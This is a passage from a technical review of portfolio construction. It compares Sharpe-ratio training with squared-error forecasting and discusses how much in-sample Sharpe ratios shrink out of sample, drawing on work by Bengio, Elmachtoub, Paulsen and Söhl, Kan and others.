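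$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \theta_1} = \sum_t \frac{\partial C}{\partial y_t}\,\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial \theta_1},$$

and nothing in the procedure has made this sum zero. If it isn't zero, a small step in $\theta_1$ raises $C$. Bengio concluded that training both modules together can reach a better value of $C$ with the same number of parameters.

This requires a position rule that responds smoothly to the forecast, so a rule based only on the forecast's sign won't work. It also requires that the $\theta_1$ with the lowest squared error not also have the highest $C$. Bengio thought it unlikely that the same $\theta_1$ would have both, and pointed out that the usual two-step method depends on this.

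The larger restriction is that the researcher computes $C$ on past data. Bengio's conclusion is about optimising the criterion "on a given training set". Training directly on $C$ can't do worse on that set than training on squared error, as long as it finds the best parameters, even when there is nothing to learn.

Suppose a model makes one forecast for winter months and another for summer months, and the investor holds the asset in proportion to the forecast. Two winter months returned 3 and −1 per cent, and two summer months returned 1 per cent each. Training on squared error produces a forecast of 1 per cent for both seasons, which gives equal positions and a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.71 (dividing by $n$ in the standard deviation). Training on the Sharpe ratio gives a position five times as large in summer as in winter, because summer returns were steadier, and raises the ratio to 1.22.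 If the returns were in fact independent random draws with a mean of zero, both strategies have an expected return of zero in later months.

Bengio expected training directly on the economic objective to do better on new data as well, because financial data are scarce and noisy. He tested this on 35 Canadian stocks. The gradient argument alone can't support that expectation.

### Linear positions

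For linear models, both methods have exact solutions, so it is possible to see where they part. Suppose an investor trades one asset and holds $w_t = \theta\cdot x_t$, where $x_t$ is a list of signals that may include a constant. A two-stage researcher fits a forecast of the same form and uses the forecast as the position. Dropping the time subscripts, the average squared error is $E[(r - \theta\cdot x)^2]$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

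$$\theta_{\text{SE}} = E[xx^\top]^{-1}\,E[xr].$$

To maximise the Sharpe ratio instead, write the portfolio return as $p = \theta\cdot(xr)$. Its average is $\theta\cdot E[xr]$ and the average of its square is $\theta^\top E[xx^\top r^2]\,\theta$. Let $q = (E[p])^2/E[p^2]$. Then

$$SR^2 = \frac{(E[p])^2}{E[p^2]-(E[p])^2} = \frac{q}{1-q},$$

which rises with $q$. For a profitable strategy, maximising the Sharpe ratio is therefore the same as maximising $q$, and this gives

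$$\theta_{\text{SR}} \;\propto\; E[xx^\top r^2]^{-1}\,E[xr].$$

The only difference between the two solutions is the $r^2$ in the matrix. If squared returns are unrelated to the signals, $E[xx^\top r^2]$ equals $E[r^2]$ times $E[xx^\top]$, so the solutions differ only in scale, which doesn't affect the Sharpe ratio. With a single signal and no constant, the matrices are single numbers, so the two methods give the same positions up to scale, however volatile the returns are.

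Even with constant volatility, squared returns depend slightly on the signals, because the signals predict the average return. If the expected return is 1 per cent and the volatility 5 per cent, the expected squared return is 26 squared percentage points instead of 25. When the signals follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the expected return is linear in them, this dependence changes only the scale of the solution.

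How much the positions differ depends on whether the signals also predict volatility. Training on the Sharpe ratio can gain very little from a valuation ratio that helps predict next month's average return but not its variability, and much more from a signal such as recent volatility.

### A regression with a constant target

The solution for the Sharpe ratio can also be found by least squares. When the expectations are replaced with averages over the data, $\theta_{\text{SR}}$ is proportional to the coefficients from regressing the number 1 on the products $x_t r_{t+1}$, without an intercept. These coefficients combine the signals so that profit is as close as possible, in the least-squares sense, to the same amount every month. In the four-month example, they are 0.2 for winter and 1 for summer, the five-to-one ratio found above.

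*The Sampling Error in Estimates of Mean-Variance Efficient Portfolio Weights* (Britten-Jones, 1999) shows that the weights of efficient portfolios can be estimated and tested like ordinary regression coefficients. The usual t- and F-tests are exact when returns are normally distributed. Britten-Jones applied them to 20 years of returns on 11 national stock indexes and found large sampling errors in the weights.

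Brandt and Santa-Clara (2004), in *Dynamic Portfolio Selection by Augmenting the Asset Space*, extended the idea to positions that change with the signals. They treat each product of a signal and an asset's return as the return on a "managed portfolio", which holds that asset in proportion to the signal. With two risky assets, a constant and four signals, there are ten managed portfolios. The investor can choose a fixed mix of these ten with the standard formula for a fixed portfolio, and the resulting holdings of the two assets still vary from month to month with the signals.

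Their investor maximises the average of $p - \frac{\gamma}{2}p^2$. As with mean-variance utility, if the positions can be scaled freely, the best proportions are those with the highest Sharpe ratio. So training a linear rule on the Sharpe ratio, without costs or limits, doesn't require the gradient methods that a neural network does.

Brandt and Santa-Clara argue that fitting positions directly is safer than modeling returns first, because any model of the return distribution would be misspecified. Direct fitting also takes fewer estimates. For ten assets, it needs ten functions of the signals, one for each position, whereas modeling returns needs ten for the averages and 55 for the variances and covariances. However, Brandt and Santa-Clara acknowledge that a linear position rule also limits which return distributions the strategy can suit.

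They add that a signal can predict both the average and the variance of returns and still be useless for choosing positions, because the effects cancel. This happens only if the expected return rises in proportion to the variance (ignoring the small squared-mean term). Their example is a signal that leaves the asset's Sharpe ratio constant, but the investor should then still hold less when volatility is high.

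### Calm and turbulent months

Suppose a signal gives the direction of a trade, and the investor knows in advance whether the coming month will be calm or turbulent. Calm and turbulent months are equally frequent. On average, one unit held in the direction of the signal earns 0.5 per cent in calm months, with a volatility of 2 per cent, and 1 per cent in turbulent months, with a volatility of 8 per cent.

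With enough data, squared-error training finds the correct forecasts, 0.5 and 1. An investor whose positions are proportional to these forecasts holds twice as much in the turbulent months. The average return is (0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/2 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is 5.71, so the monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.11.

The position with the best Sharpe ratio is the expected return in each kind of month divided by the expected squared return. That gives $0.5/(2^2+0.5^2) = 0.118$ for calm months and $1/(8^2+1^2) = 0.015$ for turbulent ones. The table compares these positions with those from some simpler rules, all scaled so that the calm position is 1.

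| Position rule | Calm | Turbulent | Monthly Sharpe ratio | Annual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the forecast | 1 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Same position every month | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Forecast divided by volatility | 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Forecast divided by variance | 1 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Best possible | 1 | 0.131 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The investor who ignores the forecasts and always holds the same amount does better than the one who holds positions in proportion to them, even though the forecasts are exactly right and have an R² of 0.18 per cent compared with a constant. This is because the second investor's positions are largest in the months when each unit of return carries the most risk.

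Dividing the forecast by the variance gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.1963, which matches the best possible value to four decimal places. A researcher who forecasts returns first and then sets positions can therefore get nearly all of the improvement by also forecasting volatility and changing the position rule, without changing the training loss. An experiment that compares a Sharpe-trained network with squared-error forecasts in unscaled positions may mostly measure the value of scaling by volatility.

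The same approach works when the return forecast is wrong. Suppose the investor holds $w = \theta\cdot x/\sigma^2(x)$, where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the correct variance given the signals. Repeating the derivation, and ignoring the squared expected return because it is small beside the variance, gives

$$\theta \;\propto\; E\!\left[\frac{xx^\top}{\sigma^2(x)}\right]^{-1} E\!\left[\frac{x\,r}{\sigma^2(x)}\right].$$

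These are the coefficients of weighted least squares, which divides each squared error by that month's variance. The derivation doesn't require the true expected return to be linear in the signals, so a misspecified linear model can still get almost the same positions from weighted squared error as from the Sharpe ratio.

The two objectives no longer give the same positions if the variances are wrong, or if the investor faces position limits or trades only on the sign of the forecast, as in Skouras's example. With several assets, the investor needs the whole covariance matrix for each value of the signals. Brandt and Santa-Clara warn that it is notoriously hard to estimate such a matrix while ensuring that no portfolio has a negative variance. This difficulty is a practical reason to fit positions directly.

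### When the model is correct

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares two-stage and direct estimation for a broad class of decisions, including portfolio choice and how much stock a shop should order. It starts with a model of the whole distribution of outcomes, with parameters $\theta$. For each $\theta$, the decision $w_\theta$ would minimize expected cost if the model were true.

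Two-stage estimation chooses $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, so it picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. For normal returns with constant volatility, this is the same as squared-error training. Direct estimation chooses the $\theta$ whose decisions $w_\theta$ would have had the lowest average loss on the observed data. Regret here is measured in expected loss, not realised loss. The Sharpe ratio doesn't fit this framework because it isn't an average over observations, but Brandt and Santa-Clara's utility does, and it leads to the same proportions.

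If the model is well specified, so that some $\theta_0$ gives the true distribution, two-stage and direct estimation both converge to $\theta_0$, and their regret shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that in large samples two-stage estimation has lower regret on average and is no more likely than direct estimation to exceed any given level of regret.

To see why, consider an estimate $\hat\theta$ close to $\theta_0$. Expected cost is at its minimum at $\theta_0$, so it is flat there, and the regret is approximately

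$$R \approx \tfrac12\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0)^\top H\,(\hat\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the cost curves upwards around the minimum. Regret is therefore a weighted squared error in the parameters. By the Cramér–Rao bound, a classical limit on the precision of estimates, maximum likelihood has the smallest possible variance in large samples under standard conditions. It wins whatever the weights in $H$ are. Direct estimation learns about $\theta$ only through the costs and so wastes some of the information in the data.

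In the linear case, training on the Sharpe ratio instead of squared error makes the estimated weights only slightly less precise. With independent normal signals and normal returns of constant volatility, it multiplies the variance of the error in the weights' proportions by about $1 + 2\,SR^2$ in large samples, where $SR$ is the Sharpe ratio per period. For monthly data and an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the increase is about 4 per cent. The results were similarly close in Skouras's simulations, where the model was also correct.

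### When the model is wrong

With a misspecified model, more data can't remove all of the regret. As the sample grows, maximum likelihood converges to the parameters that best describe the data, while direct estimation converges to the parameters that lead to the best decisions the model allows. The limiting regret of direct estimation is therefore never higher than that of two-stage estimation, and it is usually lower. Bengio's argument does hold for new data in this case, because the average result on a large enough training sample is close to the expected result.

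A model is well specified only if it is correct about everything the position rule depends on. In the example with calm and turbulent months, the model of average returns is correct, but positions proportional to the forecast are right only if volatility is constant, so the complete model is misspecified. Even with unlimited data, two-stage estimation stays at a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.11, while direct estimation with the same linear rule reaches 0.20.

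Elmachtoub and colleagues ran a portfolio test of the same kind. They simulated two independent assets, one twice as volatile as the other, and used between 10 and 50 observations to estimate the average returns. Two-stage estimation had the lowest regret when the model had the correct volatilities, but direct estimation did better when they swapped the two volatilities in the model.

The swap doesn't affect the two-stage estimates of the average returns, which are the sample averages either way. The harm comes from the optimiser, which holds too much of the riskier asset. Direct estimation can distort the return estimates to compensate, much as Butler and Kwon found with errors in the covariance matrix.

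They also tested a method that skips the model and picks the decision with the lowest average cost on the data. It performed worst when the model was correct and best when the model was wrong. When decisions depend on signals, a researcher using this method has to restrict the positions to some family of functions of the signals, such as linear rules or a neural network. Without this restriction, the method would choose the perfect position for every past date but would provide no rule for future dates.

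The theory assumes independent observations from one unchanging distribution, smooth expected costs and a unique best $\theta$. But markets change over time, and neural networks usually have many parameter settings with identical outputs. The result for correct models also favours maximum likelihood, which differs from squared error when returns have fat tails or changing volatility, so it is not a particular reason to use an unweighted regression on raw returns.

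### When the model is slightly wrong

Every model of returns is wrong to some degree, so a theorem is hard to apply if its conclusion reverses at the smallest error. In one experiment on ordering inventory, Elmachtoub and colleagues made the model's assumed volatilities gradually less accurate. Two-stage estimation did best when the model was nearly correct, and the ranking of the methods gradually reversed as the errors grew.

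*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) explains the gradual change by splitting regret into a constant part that remains with unlimited data, a part that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and a part that shrinks like $1/n$. Direct estimation is at least as good on the first two parts, whatever the model.

Direct estimation's advantage on the $1/\sqrt n$ part comes from the slope of the expected cost. It targets the $\theta$ that minimizes expected cost within the model, where the slope is zero and small errors in $\theta$ have only a squared effect. When the model is wrong, two-stage estimation usually targets a $\theta$ where the slope is not zero, so small errors raise or lower the cost in proportion to their size and make the regret more variable.

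If the model is nearly correct, the constant part and the slope are both close to zero, so the $1/n$ part determines which method does better. Two-stage estimation can then do better because its estimates vary less. The benefit is mainly a lower chance of very large regret, and Elmachtoub and colleagues describe it as relatively minor.

How much a model's error matters depends on the amount of data. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the size of the model's error with the sampling error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. When the model's error is much smaller than the sampling error, two-stage estimation has the lowest regret. When it is much larger, direct estimation has lower regret than two-stage estimation, and choosing the decision without a model has the lowest. When the two errors are about equal, two-stage estimation has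 lower variance and direct estimation has lower bias, so either can have the lower regret.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. Lan and colleagues show that some errors have almost no effect on the decision compared with sampling noise. For example, a small departure from the model may look just like a change in its parameters, and both methods then account for it by estimating different parameter values. This is another reason why a case for direct training has to show that the return model's error changes the positions, not only that the model is wrong.

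Longer samples favour direct estimation, because sampling error shrinks and the model's error doesn't. For a given model, scarce and noisy data therefore favour two-stage estimation, the opposite of what Bengio expected. Bengio's case is stronger if the researcher has to use a very small model because data are scarce, since such a model is more likely to be badly wrong. Even a correct model can be a poor choice if it has many parameters, as Elmachtoub and colleagues cautioned in 2023, because errors in estimating them may do more harm than the bias of a simpler model.

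## How much of a fitted Sharpe ratio survives on new data

Even a correct model has a lower Sharpe ratio on new data than on the data used to fit it. Paulsen and Söhl attribute the drop to noise fit and estimation error. Noise fit raises the in-sample ratio because the fitted parameters exploit chance movements that won't recur. Those movements also pull the parameters away from their best values, and this estimation error lowers the out-of-sample ratio.

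Suppose the best parameters have a true Sharpe ratio of 1, while the fitted ones have a ratio of 1.4 on past data and 0.7 on new data. Noise fit accounts for 0.4 of the drop from 1.4 to 0.7, and estimation error accounts for the other 0.3. Standard significance tests and the adjusted R-squared correct only for noise fit, so they estimate how an investor who knew the best parameters would perform, but real investors have to use fitted ones.

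### The k/T approximation

A linear position rule amounts to a fixed mix of managed portfolios. If there are $k+1$ portfolios, only $k$ parameters matter, because doubling every weight leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged. If the investor knows the portfolios' variances and covariances, the portfolios can be recombined into $k+1$ uncorrelated ones, each with a volatility of 1, so that the first has an expected return of $S$ a year and the others have an expected return of zero. $S$ is then the highest true Sharpe ratio that any mix can have.

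After $T$ years, the measured average return of each portfolio equals its true value plus an error with standard deviation $1/\sqrt T$. Call the measured averages $a_0, \dots, a_k$. Because the portfolios are uncorrelated and equally volatile, the best in-sample weights are proportional to these averages, and the in-sample ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_j a_j^2}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}} = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j a_j^2}\,.$$

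The first portfolio contributes about $S^2$ to the sum, and each of the $k$ worthless ones contributes $1/T$ on average. On new data only the first portfolio earns anything, but the investor still bears the volatility of all of them. Therefore

$$SR_{\text{in}} \approx \sqrt{S^2 + \frac kT}\,, \qquad SR_{\text{out}} \approx \frac{S^2}{\sqrt{S^2 + k/T}}\,.$$

Dividing the second by the first gives the replication ratio, the share of the in-sample ratio that survives on average:

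$$\frac{SR_{\text{out}}}{SR_{\text{in}}} \approx \frac{S^2}{S^2 + k/T} = \frac{TS^2}{TS^2 + k}\,.$$

$TS^2$ is the square of the t-statistic that the best strategy would have on average, so half of the ratio survives when the number of parameters equals the squared t-statistic. With ten years of data:

| True ratio | Parameters | In-sample | Out-of-sample | Replication ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
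| 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 91% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.32 | 0.30 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.12 | 0.22 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3.20 | 0.08 | 2% |

For a true ratio of 1 and ten parameters, the exact expected ratios under Paulsen and Söhl's assumptions are 1.42 in sample and 0.69 on new data, so the approximation is good in this case. If the true ratio $S$ is 0, ten parameters fitted to ten years of noise still produce an in-sample ratio of about 1.

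### The Sharpe information criterion

Nobody knows $S$, but the in-sample ratio gives an estimate of it. Replacing $S^2$ by $SR_{\text{in}}^2 - k/T$ in the formula for the out-of-sample ratio gives

$$\text{SRIC} = SR_{\text{in}} - \frac{k}{T\,SR_{\text{in}}}\,,$$

which is Paulsen and Söhl's Sharpe ratio information criterion. A strategy with five parameters and an in-sample ratio of 1 over ten years has a criterion of 0.5. They proved that its average equals the average out-of-sample ratio exactly, provided that the covariances are known and the errors in the average returns are normal. With long samples, noise fit and estimation error each account for half of the correction, and the result also holds approximately for smooth non-linear rules.

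The criterion is correct on average, but a single value can be far off. The training years may have been lucky or unlucky for the best strategy itself, which adds an error of about $1/\sqrt T$, or 0.32 for ten years. The value can also be far too low when the in-sample ratio is small. For example, an in-sample ratio of 0.3 with five parameters and ten years gives −1.37, although even a strategy fitted to pure noise has an expected return of zero. These low values offset the ones that are too high.

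Paulsen and Söhl also write that with one year of data, 18 parameters are enough to reduce a true ratio of 3 to zero out of sample. This figure comes from a cruder version of the correction, $3 - 18/(2\times 3)$, which fails with so many parameters and so little data. The formula above gives an out-of-sample ratio of 1.7.

The criterion is most useful for deciding how large a model should be. Paulsen and Söhl simulated ten years of returns on 20 assets, each with a true ratio of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with each of the others. The criterion was highest for a portfolio of four assets, and the approximation gives the same answer. Going from four assets to twenty raises the best possible ratio from 1.26 to 1.38 but lowers the expected out-of-sample ratio from 1.16 to 0.98. As a rough rule for small models, an extra parameter is worth adding if it raises the true squared Sharpe ratio by more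 than $1/T$.

Akaike's criterion, the usual one for models fitted by maximum likelihood, is stricter. Here it selects the model with the highest $SR_{\text{in}}^2 - 2(k+1)/T$. It penalises parameters partly because overestimated returns lead an investor to take positions that are too large, which lowers utility but not the Sharpe ratio. One simulation used five years of data and 100 independent markets, 50 with true Sharpe ratios between −0.5 and 0.5 and 50 with true ratios of zero. The models chosen by the Sharpe criterion had an average out-of-sample ratio of 0.89, against 0.36 for those chosen by Akaike's, but Akaike's led to higher mean-variance utility. Both criteria chose among the same fitted models, so this is evidence for using the Sharpe ratio to choose a model's size, not for changing how its parameters are fitted.

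### Estimated covariances

Kan, Wang and Zheng (2024), in *In-sample and Out-of-sample Sharpe Ratios of Multi-factor Asset Pricing Models*, drop the assumption that the investor knows the covariances. They assume that monthly returns are normal and independent over time, and derive the exact distributions of both ratios for an investor who estimates everything from the data. When the number of portfolios $N$ and the number of months $M$ are large, the correction divides the $k/T$ approximation of the in-sample ratio by $\sqrt{1 - N/M}$ and multiplies that of the out-of-sample ratio by the same factor. With a true ratio of 1, ten portfolios and 120 months, the in-sample ratio becomes 1.48 and the out-of-sample ratio 0.68, and the replication ratio drops from 50 to 46 per cent. With daily data the correction nearly disappears, because more frequent observations make estimates of covariances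 more precise, though not estimates of average returns.

The simple formula is also close to the exact results for smaller models. For six portfolios, ten years of data and a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.35, Kan and colleagues find an average gap of 0.71 between the annualized in-sample and out-of-sample ratios, while the $k/T$ approximation gives 0.64.

An investor can lose much more of the Sharpe ratio than the average loss suggests. With six portfolios, ten years of data and a true ratio of 0.69, an investor has a 70 per cent chance of losing more than a fifth of the ratio to estimation error. If the true ratio is 1.39, the chance is 19 per cent. Kan and colleagues therefore prefer a larger model to holding the market only if the model's average ratio in the worse half of outcomes at least matches the market's ratio. If the market's ratio is 0.35 and the investor has ten years of data,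 a model with six portfolios needs a true ratio of 0.70 to meet this standard.

### Forecasts for many assets from many signals

*In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan, 2025) studies a regression that forecasts the returns of $m$ assets from $p$ signals, with a separate coefficient for each pair, so the number of parameters, $pm$, can grow quickly. The investor fits the regression by least squares and multiplies the forecasts by the inverse covariance matrix to get positions. If signals and unexplained returns are normal and independent over time, the average in-sample profit per period exceeds the average out-of-sample profit by $pm$ divided by the number of periods. When the Sharpe ratio per period is small, the paper's formulas reduce to the $k/T$ approximation with $k = pm$.

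Jacquier and colleagues applied this to 12 commodity futures, using returns over the past five days, year and five years as signals. The large model forecast each commodity's return from a constant and the signals of all 12 commodities, so it had 37 coefficients per commodity and 444 in total. A smaller model used the same three coefficients for every commodity. For the simulations, they generated returns from a fitted version of the large model and gave each investor ten years of training data.

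| Data | Parameters | In-sample | Out-of-sample | Replication ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 444 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 38% |
| Simulated | 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 70% |
| Real prices | 444 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 9% |
| Real prices | 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 68% |

The Sharpe information criterion for the first row is 8.2 − 44.4/8.2 = 2.8, close to the simulated 3.1. The large model keeps a smaller share of its in-sample Sharpe ratio but earns five times as much as the small one, because the simulated returns follow the large model. A high replication ratio therefore doesn't prove that a strategy is better. On real prices, the small model had both a higher replication ratio and a higher out-of-sample Sharpe ratio.

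The results were robust to most of the assumptions. Fat-tailed returns lowered both Sharpe ratios but left the replication ratio almost unchanged. Signals that persist from day to day made little difference unless the correlation between successive days exceeded 0.99. Using estimated instead of true covariances mattered little when there were more days than assets, but with fewer days than assets the out-of-sample ratio was close to zero.

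Adding assets adds coefficients but also increases diversification. When one signal worked equally well on independent assets, adding assets raised both the out-of-sample ratio and the replication ratio. Even with an average correlation of 1 per cent, the replication ratio fell with each added asset, although the out-of-sample ratio still rose at first. At 10 per cent, adding assets lowered the out-of-sample ratio too.

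Jacquier and colleagues quote the fund manager Peter Muller, who would rather refine one strong strategy than combine many weak ones. The approximation supports his preference if each strategy needs its own parameters. With ten years of data, one strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 2 and ten parameters has an expected out-of-sample ratio of 1.79. Five uncorrelated strategies, each with a true ratio of 1 and ten parameters, have a higher combined true ratio of 2.24 but a lower expected out-of-sample ratio of 1.58.

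In a second test, Jacquier and colleagues drew five million random combinations of signals and periods from 39 published predictors of the US stock market, with data between 1926 and 2024. On average, the replication ratio fell with the number of signals and rose with the length of the training period, as the theory predicts. The close numerical match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they didn't know the true strength of the signals and set it to the value that made the theoretical out-of-sample ratio equal the observed one. The comparison could therefore only reveal errors in the theory's in-sample predictions.

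### Does Sharpe training overfit more than squared error?

Least squares can also overfit. Jacquier and colleagues used it to fit a model with 444 parameters, and the model lost most of its Sharpe ratio on new data. Paulsen and Söhl show that weighted least squares also matches Sharpe training for many assets if the covariances are known. The two methods then fit the same noise and lose the same amount on new data.

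A difference can arise when many assets share the same coefficients. Squared error has one term for every asset in every month, whereas a portfolio has one return per month. The test period of Barendse and Cheng, for example, contains 420 months and about 2.86 million stock-month observations. It would be wrong to conclude that Sharpe training uses only 420 numbers. If the position in stock $i$ is $\theta\cdot x_{i,t}$, the portfolio return is

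$$p_{t+1} = \theta\cdot\sum_i x_{i,t}\,r_{i,t+1}\,,$$

and the sum includes every stock. Both methods learn which signals go with high returns from the same products of signals and returns.

Least squares also has to estimate how the signals vary together, which it can do from all the stock-months, whereas Sharpe training has to estimate how the managed portfolios' returns vary together, with only one observation per month. With 420 signals and 420 months, some set of weights usually gives a linear rule exactly the same profit every month, which makes its in-sample Sharpe ratio infinite. Least squares would still have about 6,800 observations per coefficient in a sample of that size.

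When there are fewer signals than months, Kan and colleagues' correction approximates how much estimating the covariances lowers the out-of-sample Sharpe ratio. With 420 months of data, the loss is about 5 per cent for 42 managed portfolios and 29 per cent for 210. Ordinary least squares ignores these covariances, so its positions can fall short of the best Sharpe ratio even with unlimited data. Sharpe training therefore does better when there are few signals and the covariances matter, and squared error does better when there are many signals.

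Koshiyama and colleagues use an average of separate Sharpe ratios, which lies between the two because the network learns from thousands of track records instead of one.

Millions of observations are worth much less if the stocks move together. For a single coefficient, let $c$ be the average correlation between two stocks' products of signal and unexplained return. Then $N$ stocks carry as much information as

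$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,c}$$

independent ones. For a signal that is the same for every stock, such as an interest rate, $c$ is simply the correlation of the unexplained returns. If it is 0.2, then 500 stocks count as five. For a signal that varies independently from stock to stock, $c$ is zero and all 500 count. Most signals lie in between. If two stocks' signals have a correlation of 0.3 and their unexplained returns one of 0.2, then $c$ is 0.06 and 500 stocks count as 16.

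Correlations of this size are common. Barendse and Cheng ranked stocks by market value each month and found that the ranks of 62 per cent of stock pairs had a correlation over time of at least 0.3 in absolute value. For the ratio of book value to market value, the share was 40 per cent. When they allowed any amount of correlation between stocks' signals, their upper bound on the error of a neural network fitted by squared error depended on the number of months, and adding stocks didn't lower it. The bound covers the worst case, so actual errors may be smaller.

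Barendse and Cheng also simulated the problem. They trained a network on 360 months of data with 25 signals, one of which was common to all assets. They then tested whether the Sharpe ratio of a market-timing strategy differed from the one that perfect forecasts would give, using a test that ignores forecasting errors. The test should have rejected the true value 5 per cent of the time, but in a typical setting it did so 10.5 per cent of the time with 50 assets and 42 per cent with 500. Adding assets removed random noise from the index but not the network's error about the common signal, because the network still learned that signal from the same 360 months. The unexplained returns in the simulation were independent across assets, which is a more favourable condition than in any real market.

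A neural network trained on the Sharpe ratio has no obvious $k$ to put in the formulas. It may have thousands of weights, but early stopping and averaging over many copies limit how freely the weights can fit noise. The drop in the Sharpe ratio from training to validation data is a better guide to overfitting than the number of weights.

### Penalties, shrinkage and fewer parameters

Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients to the squared error. The same penalty works for a linear rule trained on the Sharpe ratio. If $\hat m$ is the vector of the managed portfolios' average returns and $\hat V$ their covariance matrix, the weights change from $\hat V^{-1}\hat m$ to

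$$(\hat V + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\hat m\,,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $I$ is the identity matrix. *Stochastic Discount Factors with Cross-Asset Spillovers* (2026) uses ridge regression in this way to maximise the squared Sharpe ratio when the number of managed portfolios is large relative to the number of dates. The penalised weights may do worse in-sample but are more robust out-of-sample.

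If two portfolios each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, an equal mix of them has a variance of 1.99 and the difference between them has a variance of 0.01, with weights scaled so that their squares add up to one. Without a penalty, the investor divides the measured return of each combination by its variance, which multiplies the return of the difference by 100. Ridge with $\lambda = 0.1$ adds 0.1 to each variance, which cuts that multiplier to about 9 but shrinks the position in the equal mix by only 5 per cent. Ridge therefore helps when the apparent profits from low-volatility combinations are mostly noise, and hurts when they are real.

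*Double Descent in Portfolio Optimization* (2024) uses a squared error to measure the harm from estimating ridge weights. The error is the average squared difference between the estimated portfolio's return and the best portfolio's return.

The benefit of a penalty depends on the number of parameters relative to the amount of data. According to *On Reference-Regulated Multiperiod Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026), a portfolio with very few assets relative to observations needs no penalty to reach the best possible Sharpe ratio in large samples. *Covariance Matrix Analysis for Optimal Portfolio Selection* (2024) gives results for minimum-variance portfolios, which need no return forecasts. For 17, 30 and 49 industry portfolios, a ridge penalty changed the monthly out-of-sample Sharpe ratio by no more than 0.001. For 100 stock portfolios, it raised the annual ratio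 from 0.55 to 0.79.

Shrinking every weight by the same fraction doesn't change the Sharpe ratio, so shrinkage affects it only by changing the proportions between weights, for example by pulling them towards equal holdings. Bodnar, Okhrin and Parolya (2016, *Optimal shrinkage-based portfolio selection in high dimensions*) derive the amount of shrinkage that maximises out-of-sample utility or the Sharpe ratio when the number of assets grows in proportion to the number of observations. Their result doesn't require returns to be normally distributed.

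### Relations that fade

The calculations so far assume that the relations between predictors and returns stay the same after the training period. If a relation weakens, the Sharpe ratio falls even for an investor who estimated every parameter perfectly. Suppose all the true coefficients halve after the training period while volatility stays the same. In the example with a true ratio of 1, ten parameters and ten years, the expected out-of-sample ratio falls from 0.71 to 0.35 and the replication ratio from 50 to 25 per cent.

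Kan and colleagues' data on seven models from academic finance show how large this effect can be. Each model combines a few factors, where a factor is the return on the market or on a portfolio such as small companies minus large ones. For each model, they found the mix of factors with the highest Sharpe ratio between 1967 and mid-1994 and held it until the end of 2021. The table converts their monthly ratios to annual ones and adds the Sharpe information criterion, which is the ratio to expect on new data if only overfitting lowered it. The last column comes from artificial histories that Kan and colleagues built by drawing random blocks, ten months long on average, from the whole period, so both halves of each history come from the same market conditions.

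| Model | Factors | In-sample | Criterion | Out-of-sample | Fall | Fall in artificial histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fama–French 3-factor | 3 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 55% | 23% |
| Carhart | 4 | 1.34 | 1.26 | 0.53 | 60% | 14% |
| Betting against beta | 2 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 0.65 | 52% | 5% |
| Fama–French 5-factor | 5 | 1.72 | 1.63 | 0.67 | 61% | 18% |
| q-factor | 4 | 2.12 | 2.07 | 0.74 | 65% | 9% |
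| Barillas–Shanken | 6 | 2.73 | 2.66 | 0.78 | 71% | 13% |
| q5 | 5 | 2.68 | 2.63 | 1.42 | 47% | 6% |

With 27 years of data and at most six factors, overfitting the weights should have lowered the Sharpe ratios very little out of sample, but they fell by about half or more. The standard error of each out-of-sample ratio is about 0.19, so bad luck can't explain most of the falls. The market alone had a Sharpe ratio of 0.63 in the later period, and only the q5 model beat it by a clearly significant margin.

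Kan and colleagues suggest that the factors' true performance changed, perhaps because investors traded on them after publication. Researchers may also have tried many factors and published the ones that had done well. The weights in this test are out-of-sample, but the choice of factors often isn't. Six of the seven models appeared after 1994, so their creators could already see some or all of the later returns. An investor who had to choose the factors in 1994 might have done worse.

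Fading relations also complicate the advice to use as much data as possible. In the running example, extending the training period from ten to twenty years raises the expected out-of-sample ratio from 0.71 to 0.82, if the relation held throughout. Now suppose it didn't exist in the ten added years. The measured return of the one useful portfolio is then only half its current value, and the out-of-sample ratio drops to

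$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 10/20}} = 0.58\,.$$

The older data reduce the noise but dilute the relation by more.

Paulsen and Söhl studied ten US industry portfolios between 1973 and 2016. Each month they chose the weights that would have given the best Sharpe ratio over a recent window of data. The fitted portfolios beat equal weights when the window was two years or shorter, but did worse than equal weights when it was three years or longer, even though longer windows should reduce estimation error. This is probably because industries that have done well tend to keep doing well for some months but not for years. Most of the advantage of short windows came from the first part of the period, so this pattern may have faded.

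Relations can also reverse suddenly. Wood and colleagues point to crashes in momentum strategies, which buy recent winners and short recent losers. Their network keeps the same parameters for five years at a time, so it can respond to a reversal only through changes in its inputs, and only in ways it learned from earlier data.

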